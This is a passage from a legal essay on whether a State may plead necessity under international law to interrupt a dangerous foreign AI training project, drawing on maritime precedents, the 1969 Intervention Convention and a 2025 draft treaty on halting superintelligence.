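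Pufendorf proposed a compromise in which a person who sacrifices another's property to save his own bears part of the loss, even if the sacrificed property would have perished anyway. Partial compensation seems fair for the laboratory, whose work created the danger. The data centre's other customers, who had nothing to do with the project, have a better claim to full compensation.

Compensation could also ruin a small State that interrupts a very expensive project. In an investment case against the Czech Republic, the arbitrator Ian Brownlie argued that tribunals should consider how an award would affect a country's population. The majority still awarded more than $350 million, about as much as the country's annual health budget. Manton thinks tribunals should give Brownlie's concern more weight when a State has established necessity. Crawford would let such a State delay payment but would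 not reduce the amount.

An acting State should therefore expect to pay something, although no settled rule determines how much.

### Justified or merely excused

If the acting State has to pay, one may ask whether it did anything wrong. Vaughan Lowe, a British international lawyer, raised this question in 1999 with the example of a driver who speeds to take a patient to hospital. The law could permit speeding in emergencies, a justification that means the driver does nothing wrong. Or it could keep the speed limit for everyone and let the authorities choose not to prosecute her, which works like an excuse. Lowe thought the first approach might lead more drivers to ignore the limit, and he criticised the Commission for mixing the two kinds of defence.

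The phrase "circumstance precluding wrongfulness" suggests a justification. In *Self-Defence as a Circumstance Precluding Wrongfulness*, Paddeu uses "justification" as shorthand for all six defences, but expressly leaves open the debate over justification and excuse. In *The Use of Force and Defences in the Law of State Responsibility*, Vidmar (2015) classifies necessity as an excuse. He argues that only an exception within the primary rule can make an act lawful, whereas the rules on State responsibility deal with the consequences of a breach.

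Manton agrees with Vidmar and points out that the Court wrote in the Danube case that necessity can "exonerate" a State "from its responsibility". But Sloane quotes another passage of the same judgment, in which the Court called necessity a ground for "precluding the wrongfulness" of an act. Because the Court used both descriptions, its wording does not settle whether a successful plea removes the wrongfulness of the act or only the State's responsibility for it.

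Sloane compares Article 25 to the lesser-evil defence in national law, which he describes as a justification. Vidmar replies, in effect, that this comparison does not settle how to classify Article 25, because choosing the lesser evil can support either a justification or an excuse.

Manton also argues that a duty to compensate makes little sense if the act was not wrongful. This argument is less convincing, because States sometimes have to pay for lawful acts, such as taking property for a public purpose, an example the International Law Commission gives. Manton answers that such duties come from particular primary rules, and that most obligations have no such rule attached. But the duty to compensate after a successful plea of necessity also needs a specific rule, and custom could attach that rule to a justified act as easily as to an excused one.

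Whether necessity justifies or merely excuses the interruption could affect how the host State may respond. If necessity justified it, there was no wrongful act, and the host State may not take countermeasures. If necessity only excused it, the act was still wrongful, but Article 49 of the ILC Articles allows countermeasures only against a State that is responsible for a wrongful act. The host State could therefore take them if the excuse reduced the acting State's responsibility, but not if it removed that responsibility entirely. Under either classification, the host State could take countermeasures if the acting State later refused to pay compensation it owed, and the host State may always remove intruders from its own networks.

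Whether a State that helps is responsible depends more clearly on whether necessity is a justification or an excuse. Suppose a third State knowingly lets the acting State run the operation through its servers. Under Article 16, a State is responsible for knowingly helping another commit a wrongful act if the act would also be wrongful for the helper to commit. If necessity justifies the interruption, the third State has not helped with anything wrongful. If necessity is only an excuse, the third State needs a defence of its own. It could plead necessity if its own population was in danger. Otherwise it would have to argue that it was protecting the international community as a whole.

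Vidmar's main concern is precedent. He argues that excused conduct cannot count as practice in support of a new customary right, because everyone involved still treats it as a breach. His argument is about the use of force, but it applies equally to interference with networks. Governments that accepted one interruption as an excused breach would not be recognising a general right to enter foreign laboratories.

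This advantage is real but limited. Even as a justification, necessity would cover only an act that met the conditions of Article 25 on its own facts, so it would not create a general right to intrude either. A government that wanted to interrupt another laboratory would cite the earlier case whether necessity had been classed as a justification or an excuse. But treating it as an excuse makes it harder for that government to claim that such operations are normal, which is a good reason to prefer Vidmar's classification.

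### The acting State decides at its own risk

No court can approve the interruption in advance if the acting State has only days to act. Its government must decide whether the conditions are met, but that decision is not final. If a tribunal rejects the plea five years later, the interruption was wrongful from the first day and the State owes full reparation. The host State takes a similar risk if it responds with countermeasures, which would be unlawful if the plea turned out to be sound.

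Before a tribunal, the acting State bears the burden of proof, so it loses if the evidence for and against the peril is evenly balanced. Manton therefore criticises the LG&E tribunal for requiring the investors to prove that Argentina had contributed to its crisis. The arbitrator Brigitte Stern took a similar approach in two later Argentine cases. Because it is awkward for a State to prove that it did *not* contribute to a danger, a tribunal could ask the host State to identify a contribution by the acting State, such as a shipment of chips, before the acting State has to answer.

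Often no tribunal will be able to hear the case. The International Court of Justice could decide the Danube dispute because Hungary and Slovakia had submitted it jointly. States can also accept the Court's compulsory jurisdiction in advance, but it applies only between States that have both accepted it, and many add exceptions.

Neither the United States nor China, the two leading AI powers, accepts the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. The United States announced its withdrawal in 1985, after the Court had agreed to hear Nicaragua's case against it, and China has no acceptance in force. Britain, Germany and Japan accept the Court's jurisdiction with reservations, while France withdrew in 1974. If the United States interrupted work at a Chinese laboratory, or China did so at an American one, the Court could not rule on the plea of necessity unless both governments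 agreed or a treaty between them gave it jurisdiction.

A case brought under a treaty may be limited to questions about that treaty. Iran used a 1955 treaty of friendship and commerce to sue the United States over American attacks on its oil platforms. Paddeu recounts that the United States relied on the treaty's exception for essential security interests and, separately, on self-defence under the ILC Articles. The Court considered self-defence only when interpreting the treaty's exception and did not address the separate defence. If a technology treaty had a similar exception, a court could likewise decide the case without applying Article 25.

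The UN General Assembly could also ask the Court for an advisory opinion without the consent of the States concerned, as it did about Israel's wall. The opinion would not be binding, but it would include an independent assessment of the plea.

### A plea that nobody may be able to test

Charles de Visscher, a Belgian lawyer, wrote during the First World War that necessity without a court to control it was "the negation of the law". He argued that in national law a judge weighs the interests and checks whether the person pleading necessity caused the danger, while between States the stronger one decides. Sloane makes a similar objection today and adds that the threshold for necessity may "atrophy" as more governments plead it in situations that are painful but not desperate.

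Manton replies that the courts have not relaxed the conditions for the plea. In the Argentine cases under treaties other than the one with the United States, every tribunal that considered the customary plea rejected it. This record should ease the fear that tribunals will relax the conditions, but it is little guide to disputes that never reach a tribunal. Investors could sue Argentina because it had agreed to arbitration in advance, which a State that interrupts a foreign laboratory may not have done.

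He adds that the objection would also count against self-defence and countermeasures, which States often invoke without any court reviewing them. The comparison is fair, but the UN Charter has a safeguard for self-defence, which a State must report to the Security Council immediately. Article 25 contains no such reporting duty for necessity.

Manton's best point is that abolishing the plea would not stop governments from acting in emergencies. They would instead defend themselves with political or moral arguments that have no fixed conditions. A State that pleads necessity has to explain which interest was in danger, how it knew, which alternatives it tried and what harm it caused. Other governments, international bodies and outside experts can then check those claims and respond, even if no judge can. Sloane himself would like the plea to encourage a more open assessment of competing interests.

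The plea only works if the State admits what it did. After an airstrike, the host State usually knows that someone has attacked it, but engineers may mistake a sabotaged training run for a technical fault. If the acting State stays silent, nobody can examine its reasons, and the host State cannot ask for compensation. A government that wants its plea taken seriously should therefore record its evidence before it acts and disclose the operation as soon as disclosure would no longer defeat its purpose. If it first mentions necessity after investigators have traced the intrusion to its agencies, other States will have good reason to suspect that it invented the emergency afterwards.

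## Past action at sea and the agreements that followed

The International Law Commission's commentary on necessity cites three cases in which governments interfered with dangerous but peaceful foreign activities on the high seas. No State is sovereign there, but a ship is normally subject only to the jurisdiction of the State whose flag it flies. A government that bans, seizes or destroys foreign ships there needs the flag State's consent, a treaty or some other legal ground.

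### Seals in the North Pacific

In the early 1890s, hunters were killing so many fur seals in the open sea that Russia feared for the herds that bred on its islands. Many of the hunters sailed under the British flag, and sealing was legal outside territorial waters, which Britain recognised only up to three miles from shore. Early in 1893 Russia banned sealing within 10 nautical miles of its coast and 30 miles of the breeding islands. The Russian foreign minister defended the ban to the British ambassador as an absolute necessity, called it provisional and "essentially precautionary", and offered to negotiate a lasting settlement.

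Britain accepted the offer. Within months it agreed to keep its subjects out of the zones, and Russia agreed to limit its kill on land to 30,000 seals that year. In 1911 Russia, Britain, Japan and the United States banned sealing at sea altogether.

The United States had made a bolder claim when it seized Canadian sealing ships in the Bering Sea, arguing that it could protect its islands' seals wherever they swam. In August 1893 an arbitral tribunal rejected any such right more than three miles from shore. But it also wrote rules for both countries, including a ban on sealing within 60 miles of the American breeding islands.

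Of the three cases, Russia's comes closest to a plea of necessity, because Russia explained the urgency, kept the measure temporary and proposed talks. However, no tribunal ruled on the argument, and Russia called its measure precautionary, which fits poorly with the near-certainty of harm that the International Court of Justice later required in the Danube case.

### The bombing of the *Torrey Canyon*

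On 18 March 1967 the Liberian tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground on a reef outside British territorial waters, between the Isles of Scilly and Land's End. It was carrying 119,328 tons of crude oil, according to *International Maritime Conventions Volume III*. Salvage crews failed to refloat the ship, which broke up and spilled oil towards the coast. Ten days after the grounding, the British government began to bomb the wreck to burn the remaining oil.

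The International Law Commission calls the operation successful, but the BFI, Britain's national film institute, says that aircraft dropped bombs and aviation fuel for three days without igniting the oil sufficiently, and that slicks drifted towards Britain and France.

Britain offered no legal justification. It stressed the extreme danger and said it had resorted to bombing only after everything else had failed. Prime Minister Harold Wilson told the House of Commons on 4 April that the main aim from the first day had been to keep oil off the beaches (Hansard, 1967). Other MPs were already raising points that a tribunal would raise today. They asked about the legal implications of bombing the ship and why the government had not had the oil pumped into other tankers as soon as the ship was stranded (Hansard, 1967).

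No State protested against the bombing. This could mean that governments thought it lawful, but they also had little reason to complain. Liberia lost a wreck, France was in danger from the same oil, and the shipowners later paid the British and French governments £3 million for the pollution. A host State that lost a working laboratory would react quite differently.

### The arrest of the *Estai*

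The third case concerned Greenland halibut on the Grand Banks, a fishing ground that extends beyond Canada's 200-mile fishing zone. The regional fisheries organisation had set a total catch of 27,000 tonnes for 1995 and given the European Community about 3,400 tonnes. The Community objected, as the treaty allowed, and set itself a quota of more than 18,000 tonnes. The smaller quota therefore did not bind Spanish ships, regardless of how their fishing affected the stock.

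On 9 March 1995 Canadian officers fired warning shots, boarded the Spanish trawler *Estai* about 245 miles from the coast, and took it to port. Canada relied on its 1994 law, which described the fish stocks as threatened with extinction, and told Spain that the arrest had been necessary to stop overfishing. Spain protested, the European fisheries commissioner called the arrest piracy, and Spain sued Canada at the International Court of Justice.

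The Court never decided whether the arrest was lawful. In May 1994, ten months before the seizure, Canada had excluded disputes over such conservation measures from its acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction, and in 1998 the Court held that the exclusion covered Spain's claim. The Court also treated the minimum force needed for boarding and arrest as part of enforcing conservation measures, but only to interpret the exclusion, so an acting State could not cite this as a ruling that such force is lawful. Canada's preparations are also a poor model for anyone worried about pleas that nobody can test, because Canada had closed off judicial review before it acted.

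Six weeks after the arrest, Canada and the European Community reached an agreement. Canada dropped the prosecution and stopped applying its rules to Spanish and Portuguese ships, and both sides accepted new quotas and independent observers on board. A critic could cite the quick agreement against a plea of necessity, because it suggests that negotiation alone could have worked. Canada could answer that the negotiations succeeded only because it had seized a ship.

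In August 1995 a United Nations conference adopted a wider treaty, the Fish Stocks Agreement. Its parties may board and inspect one another's fishing vessels on the high seas in areas that a regional organisation manages.

None of these cases is strong authority for interfering with a laboratory. A government that enters a foreign data centre has to justify intruding on territorial sovereignty, which none of the three governments had to do. The judgment against Britain's minesweeping in Albanian waters is the closer precedent. The cases are more useful for showing that governments then agreed on rules for the next emergency.

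### What the 1969 convention allows

After the *Torrey Canyon* disaster, Britain called a special session of the UN's maritime organisation, now the International Maritime Organization (IMO). Reuters (1967) reported that officials from 16 nations met in London in May 1967 to discuss tanker design, traffic lanes and possible changes to the law of the sea. In November 1969 a conference in Brussels adopted the *International Convention Relating to Intervention on the High Seas*, which gives a coastal State the right to act against a foreign ship after an accident that threatens the State with oil pollution. According to IMO's summary of the convention, it entered into force in 1975, and a 1973 protocol extended it to other harmful substances.

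Many of the convention's terms resemble those of Article 25, but they are easier for the acting State to meet.

| Point | Article 25 | 1969 convention |
|---|---|---|
| Legal effect | A defence for a State that has broken an obligation | A right, so that a permitted measure breaks no obligation |
| Protected interest | Any essential interest | The coastline and related interests, including fishing, tourism and health |
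| Danger | A grave and imminent peril | A grave and imminent danger, after a casualty that "may reasonably be expected" to have major harmful consequences |
| Alternatives | The act must be the only way | The measure must not exceed what is reasonably necessary |
| Harm to others | No serious impairment of an essential interest | Proportionate to the actual or threatened damage |
| Consultation | No express duty | Required beforehand, except in extreme urgency |
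| The State's own contribution | Defeats the plea if substantial | No rule |
| Compensation | Left open by Article 27 | Owed for damage from excessive measures |
| Disputes | No procedure | Conciliation, then arbitration, at one party's request |

The most important difference is how the convention handles uncertainty. A 60% chance that a stranded tanker will break up and ruin a coast would probably satisfy "may reasonably be expected", although such a spill is not "certain and inevitable". A 10% chance would be more doubtful. The convention's proportionality test also considers probability, along with the size of the damage, the likelihood that the measure will work and the harm it may cause.

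Suppose, with invented figures, that the tanker has a 60% chance of causing $500 million in damage, and that bombing it has a 50% chance of preventing the spill. The damage that the bombing would avert on average is:

0.60 × 0.50 × $500 million = $150 million

If the ship and its cargo are worth $20 million, bombing them looks proportionate. But if the bombing had only a 2% chance of working, it would avert $6 million in damage on average and look excessive. The disappointing fires on the *Torrey Canyon* show why a government should have to estimate the chance of success before it destroys someone else's property.

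Before acting, the coastal State must consult the flag State and other affected States, notify the owners it knows of and take their views into account. It may also consult independent experts from a list that the maritime organisation maintains. In extreme urgency it may skip these steps, but it must always promptly report what it has done. For a laboratory, a standing list of experts whom both governments had approved in advance would be particularly valuable, because the two sides would have less to argue about once a crisis began.

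A State that complies with the convention owes no compensation under it for damaging a ship. If the State destroyed a tanker, causing $20 million in damage, when towing it away would have been enough and would have caused only $2 million, it would presumably owe the $18 million difference. The convention thus leaves the cost of necessary measures with the shipowner. This seems fair where the ship created the danger, but less fair to cargo owners who had no part in the accident.

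A treaty modelled on the convention would not cover most operations against an AI laboratory, for three reasons. The convention requires a casualty, such as a collision or a stranding, so a coastal State cannot board an undamaged tanker merely because it distrusts the crew. By analogy, a State could act after an AI system had escaped but not before training started. The convention also exempts warships and other government ships in non-commercial service, and a similar exemption would protect a military AI project. Finally, the convention applies only on the high seas, so it gives neighbouring States no right to bomb a burning tanker in a foreign harbour. A similar limit would exclude a laboratory on another State's territory.

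### The draft agreement on superintelligence

A proposal published in November 2025 would remove all three limits. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. They define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They want the United States and China to lead a coalition that halts its development, potentially for decades, and they acknowledge that the political will for this does not yet exist.

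The draft would ban new training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations in total and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, four times the limit. Anyone with more computing power than 16 leading AI chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility.

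Article XII of the draft authorises a party to take "Protective Actions" if there is "credible evidence" that a State or other actor is carrying out activities aimed at developing or deploying superintelligence in violation of the agreement's main rules, or imminently intends to. The target can be another party or a State that has never joined. The measures include cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military action to destroy hardware.

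The article also requires the action to be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council should come first, except in emergencies. As soon as security permits, the acting State must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions on which it will stop. It may not annex territory or pursue a change of government. These written conditions distinguish the proposal from Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which a rival's belief can be enough to provoke sabotage.

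A State acting under Article XII would not have to prove that the particular project would end in catastrophe, because the parties would already have agreed that superintelligence anywhere threatens all of them. The dispute would be about whether the project was aimed at superintelligence and broke the rules. This is the main advantage of agreeing on the danger in advance, because inspectors can count chips and estimate the scale of a training run, but nobody can measure the probability of extinction with much confidence. However, the parties would have to accept that some of the projects they stopped would have been harmless.

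The safeguards after the event are weaker than those of the 1969 convention. An Executive Council would review each action and could respond to an abuse with measures such as extra monitoring or a call for sanctions. Its first members would be the United States and China, so if either sabotaged the other's data centre, the government that ordered the operation would sit on the Council reviewing it. Article XII does not provide for compensation or independent arbitration, both of which States accepted in 1969 for damaged ships.

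Article XII is based on self-defence and does not mention the plea of necessity. The draft cites Article 51 of the UN Charter and claims that the scale and speed of the threat may require pre-emptive action. But Article 51 concerns armed attacks, and the laboratory is not carrying one out. Scher and colleagues cite precedents such as Stuxnet, the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and the 1998 bombing of Iraq. These show that governments sometimes use sabotage and force against technology they fear, but they do not establish that those actions were lawful.

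### Can a State agree in advance?

If the host State's consent were enough, the draft would not need to rest on self-defence. Consent is the first of the six circumstances precluding wrongfulness, but Manton notes that it fits more naturally within the primary obligation. A State gives consent before the act, so an act that stays within the terms of that consent breaches nothing and needs no excuse. A host State that had joined the agreement could not call an interruption of its network unlawful merely because it had just changed its mind.

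Consent must be clear and freely given, and it covers only what the State agreed to. A general promise to cooperate on AI safety would not permit a foreign agency to enter a laboratory's computers. Some promises in the draft are much more precise. A party would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the Executive Council's call for a challenge inspection and accept monitoring that could include a remote switch for disabling chips if nobody could verify their use. Advance consent to such measures raises few legal problems, and States already accept inspections under nuclear and chemical weapons treaties.

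A treaty should also set how much notice a State must give before its withdrawal of consent takes effect. Under the 1969 convention, the period is one year. Without a notice period, a government could withdraw its consent to an AI agreement just before starting a forbidden training run.

Whether a State can consent in advance to the use of force is a harder question. The Fish Stocks Agreement lets inspectors use limited force if a crew obstructs them or endangers their safety. The African Union's founding treaty goes further by giving the Union a right to intervene in a member State in cases of genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. Supporters of advance consent can argue that a sovereign State is free to make such promises, and that force it has accepted is not force *against* it.

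Opponents can answer that consent must exist at the time of the strike. A government that invites foreign troops wants them there when they arrive, whereas Article XII is meant for a government that is cheating and would almost certainly object to a strike. If the ban on force is peremptory, a clause that permits such a strike would be void. Even if only the ban on aggression is peremptory, the UN Charter still prevails over other treaties that conflict with it.

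The 1960 Treaty of Guarantee for Cyprus shows the practical danger that a power to act for one limited purpose can outlast that purpose. The treaty reserved to Britain, Greece and Turkey a right to "take action" to restore the island's constitutional order if consultation failed. Turkey relied on this clause when it invaded in July 1974, after a coup backed by Greece. The Security Council demanded an end to foreign military intervention, but Turkish troops are still in the north of the island. The clause did not mention force, so the case is an imperfect test of advance consent. The draft's ban on permanent occupation is a sensible response, provided that someone can enforce it.

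Article XII also states that an action meeting its conditions is not aggression. The parties can promise not to retaliate or bring claims of their own, but they cannot decide for other States whether an action is aggression, because the obligation not to commit it is owed to all States. The Security Council could still make its own finding. The host government cannot waive its civilians' protection under the law of armed conflict. Under the draft, parties should minimise harm to civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements", which is weaker than that law's ban on attacking civilian objects.

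Advance consent is therefore a good basis for inspections, remote shutdowns and carefully limited cyber operations. It could probably also cover the force that inspectors need to protect themselves at a site. It is a poor basis for an airstrike that the host government opposes at the time.

### States that stay outside

Advance consent gives the coalition no rights over a State that never joined. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a third State without its consent. A non-party that trained a system with 10²⁵ operations, ten times the limit, would not violate the agreement, so it is unclear how Article XII, which requires a violation, is supposed to apply to that State. Redrafting Article XII would remove the inconsistency but would not bind the non-party.

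Scher and colleagues expect that US and Chinese influence, along with access to chips and other benefits, would persuade nearly all other States to join. Parties could lawfully refuse to sell chips to outsiders unless they had promised otherwise. Refusing might be enough against a country with no chip industry, but not against one that had already built up a large stock of chips.

A treaty rule can come to bind States that are not parties to the treaty if States in general accept it as custom. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, adopted 15 years after the *Torrey Canyon* accident, refers to a right under both custom and treaties to take proportionate measures against pollution after an accident at sea. A similar rule for AI would also take time to develop, and it would be harder to establish because the measures would take place on another State's territory.

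The Security Council offers a faster route, since all members of the United Nations must carry out its decisions. In 2004 it required every State to take measures to keep non-State groups from obtaining nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, regardless of which treaties the State had joined. If the United States and China led the coalition, their vetoes would no longer be an obstacle, but Russia, Britain or France could still block a resolution. The draft lists an appeal to the Council as one of several steps before Protective Actions, but a Council decision could also impose the training limits on a State outside the agreement and authorise force to uphold them.

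Without such a decision, a coalition member that interrupted work at an outsider's laboratory would still have to plead necessity. The agreement could help it show that many governments regarded the danger as serious, and a record of refused offers and failed sanctions would support its claim that it had no other way to avert the danger. But the outsider could rightly answer that it had never accepted the coalition's limit, and that a training run above 10²⁴ operations does not by itself prove a grave and imminent peril.
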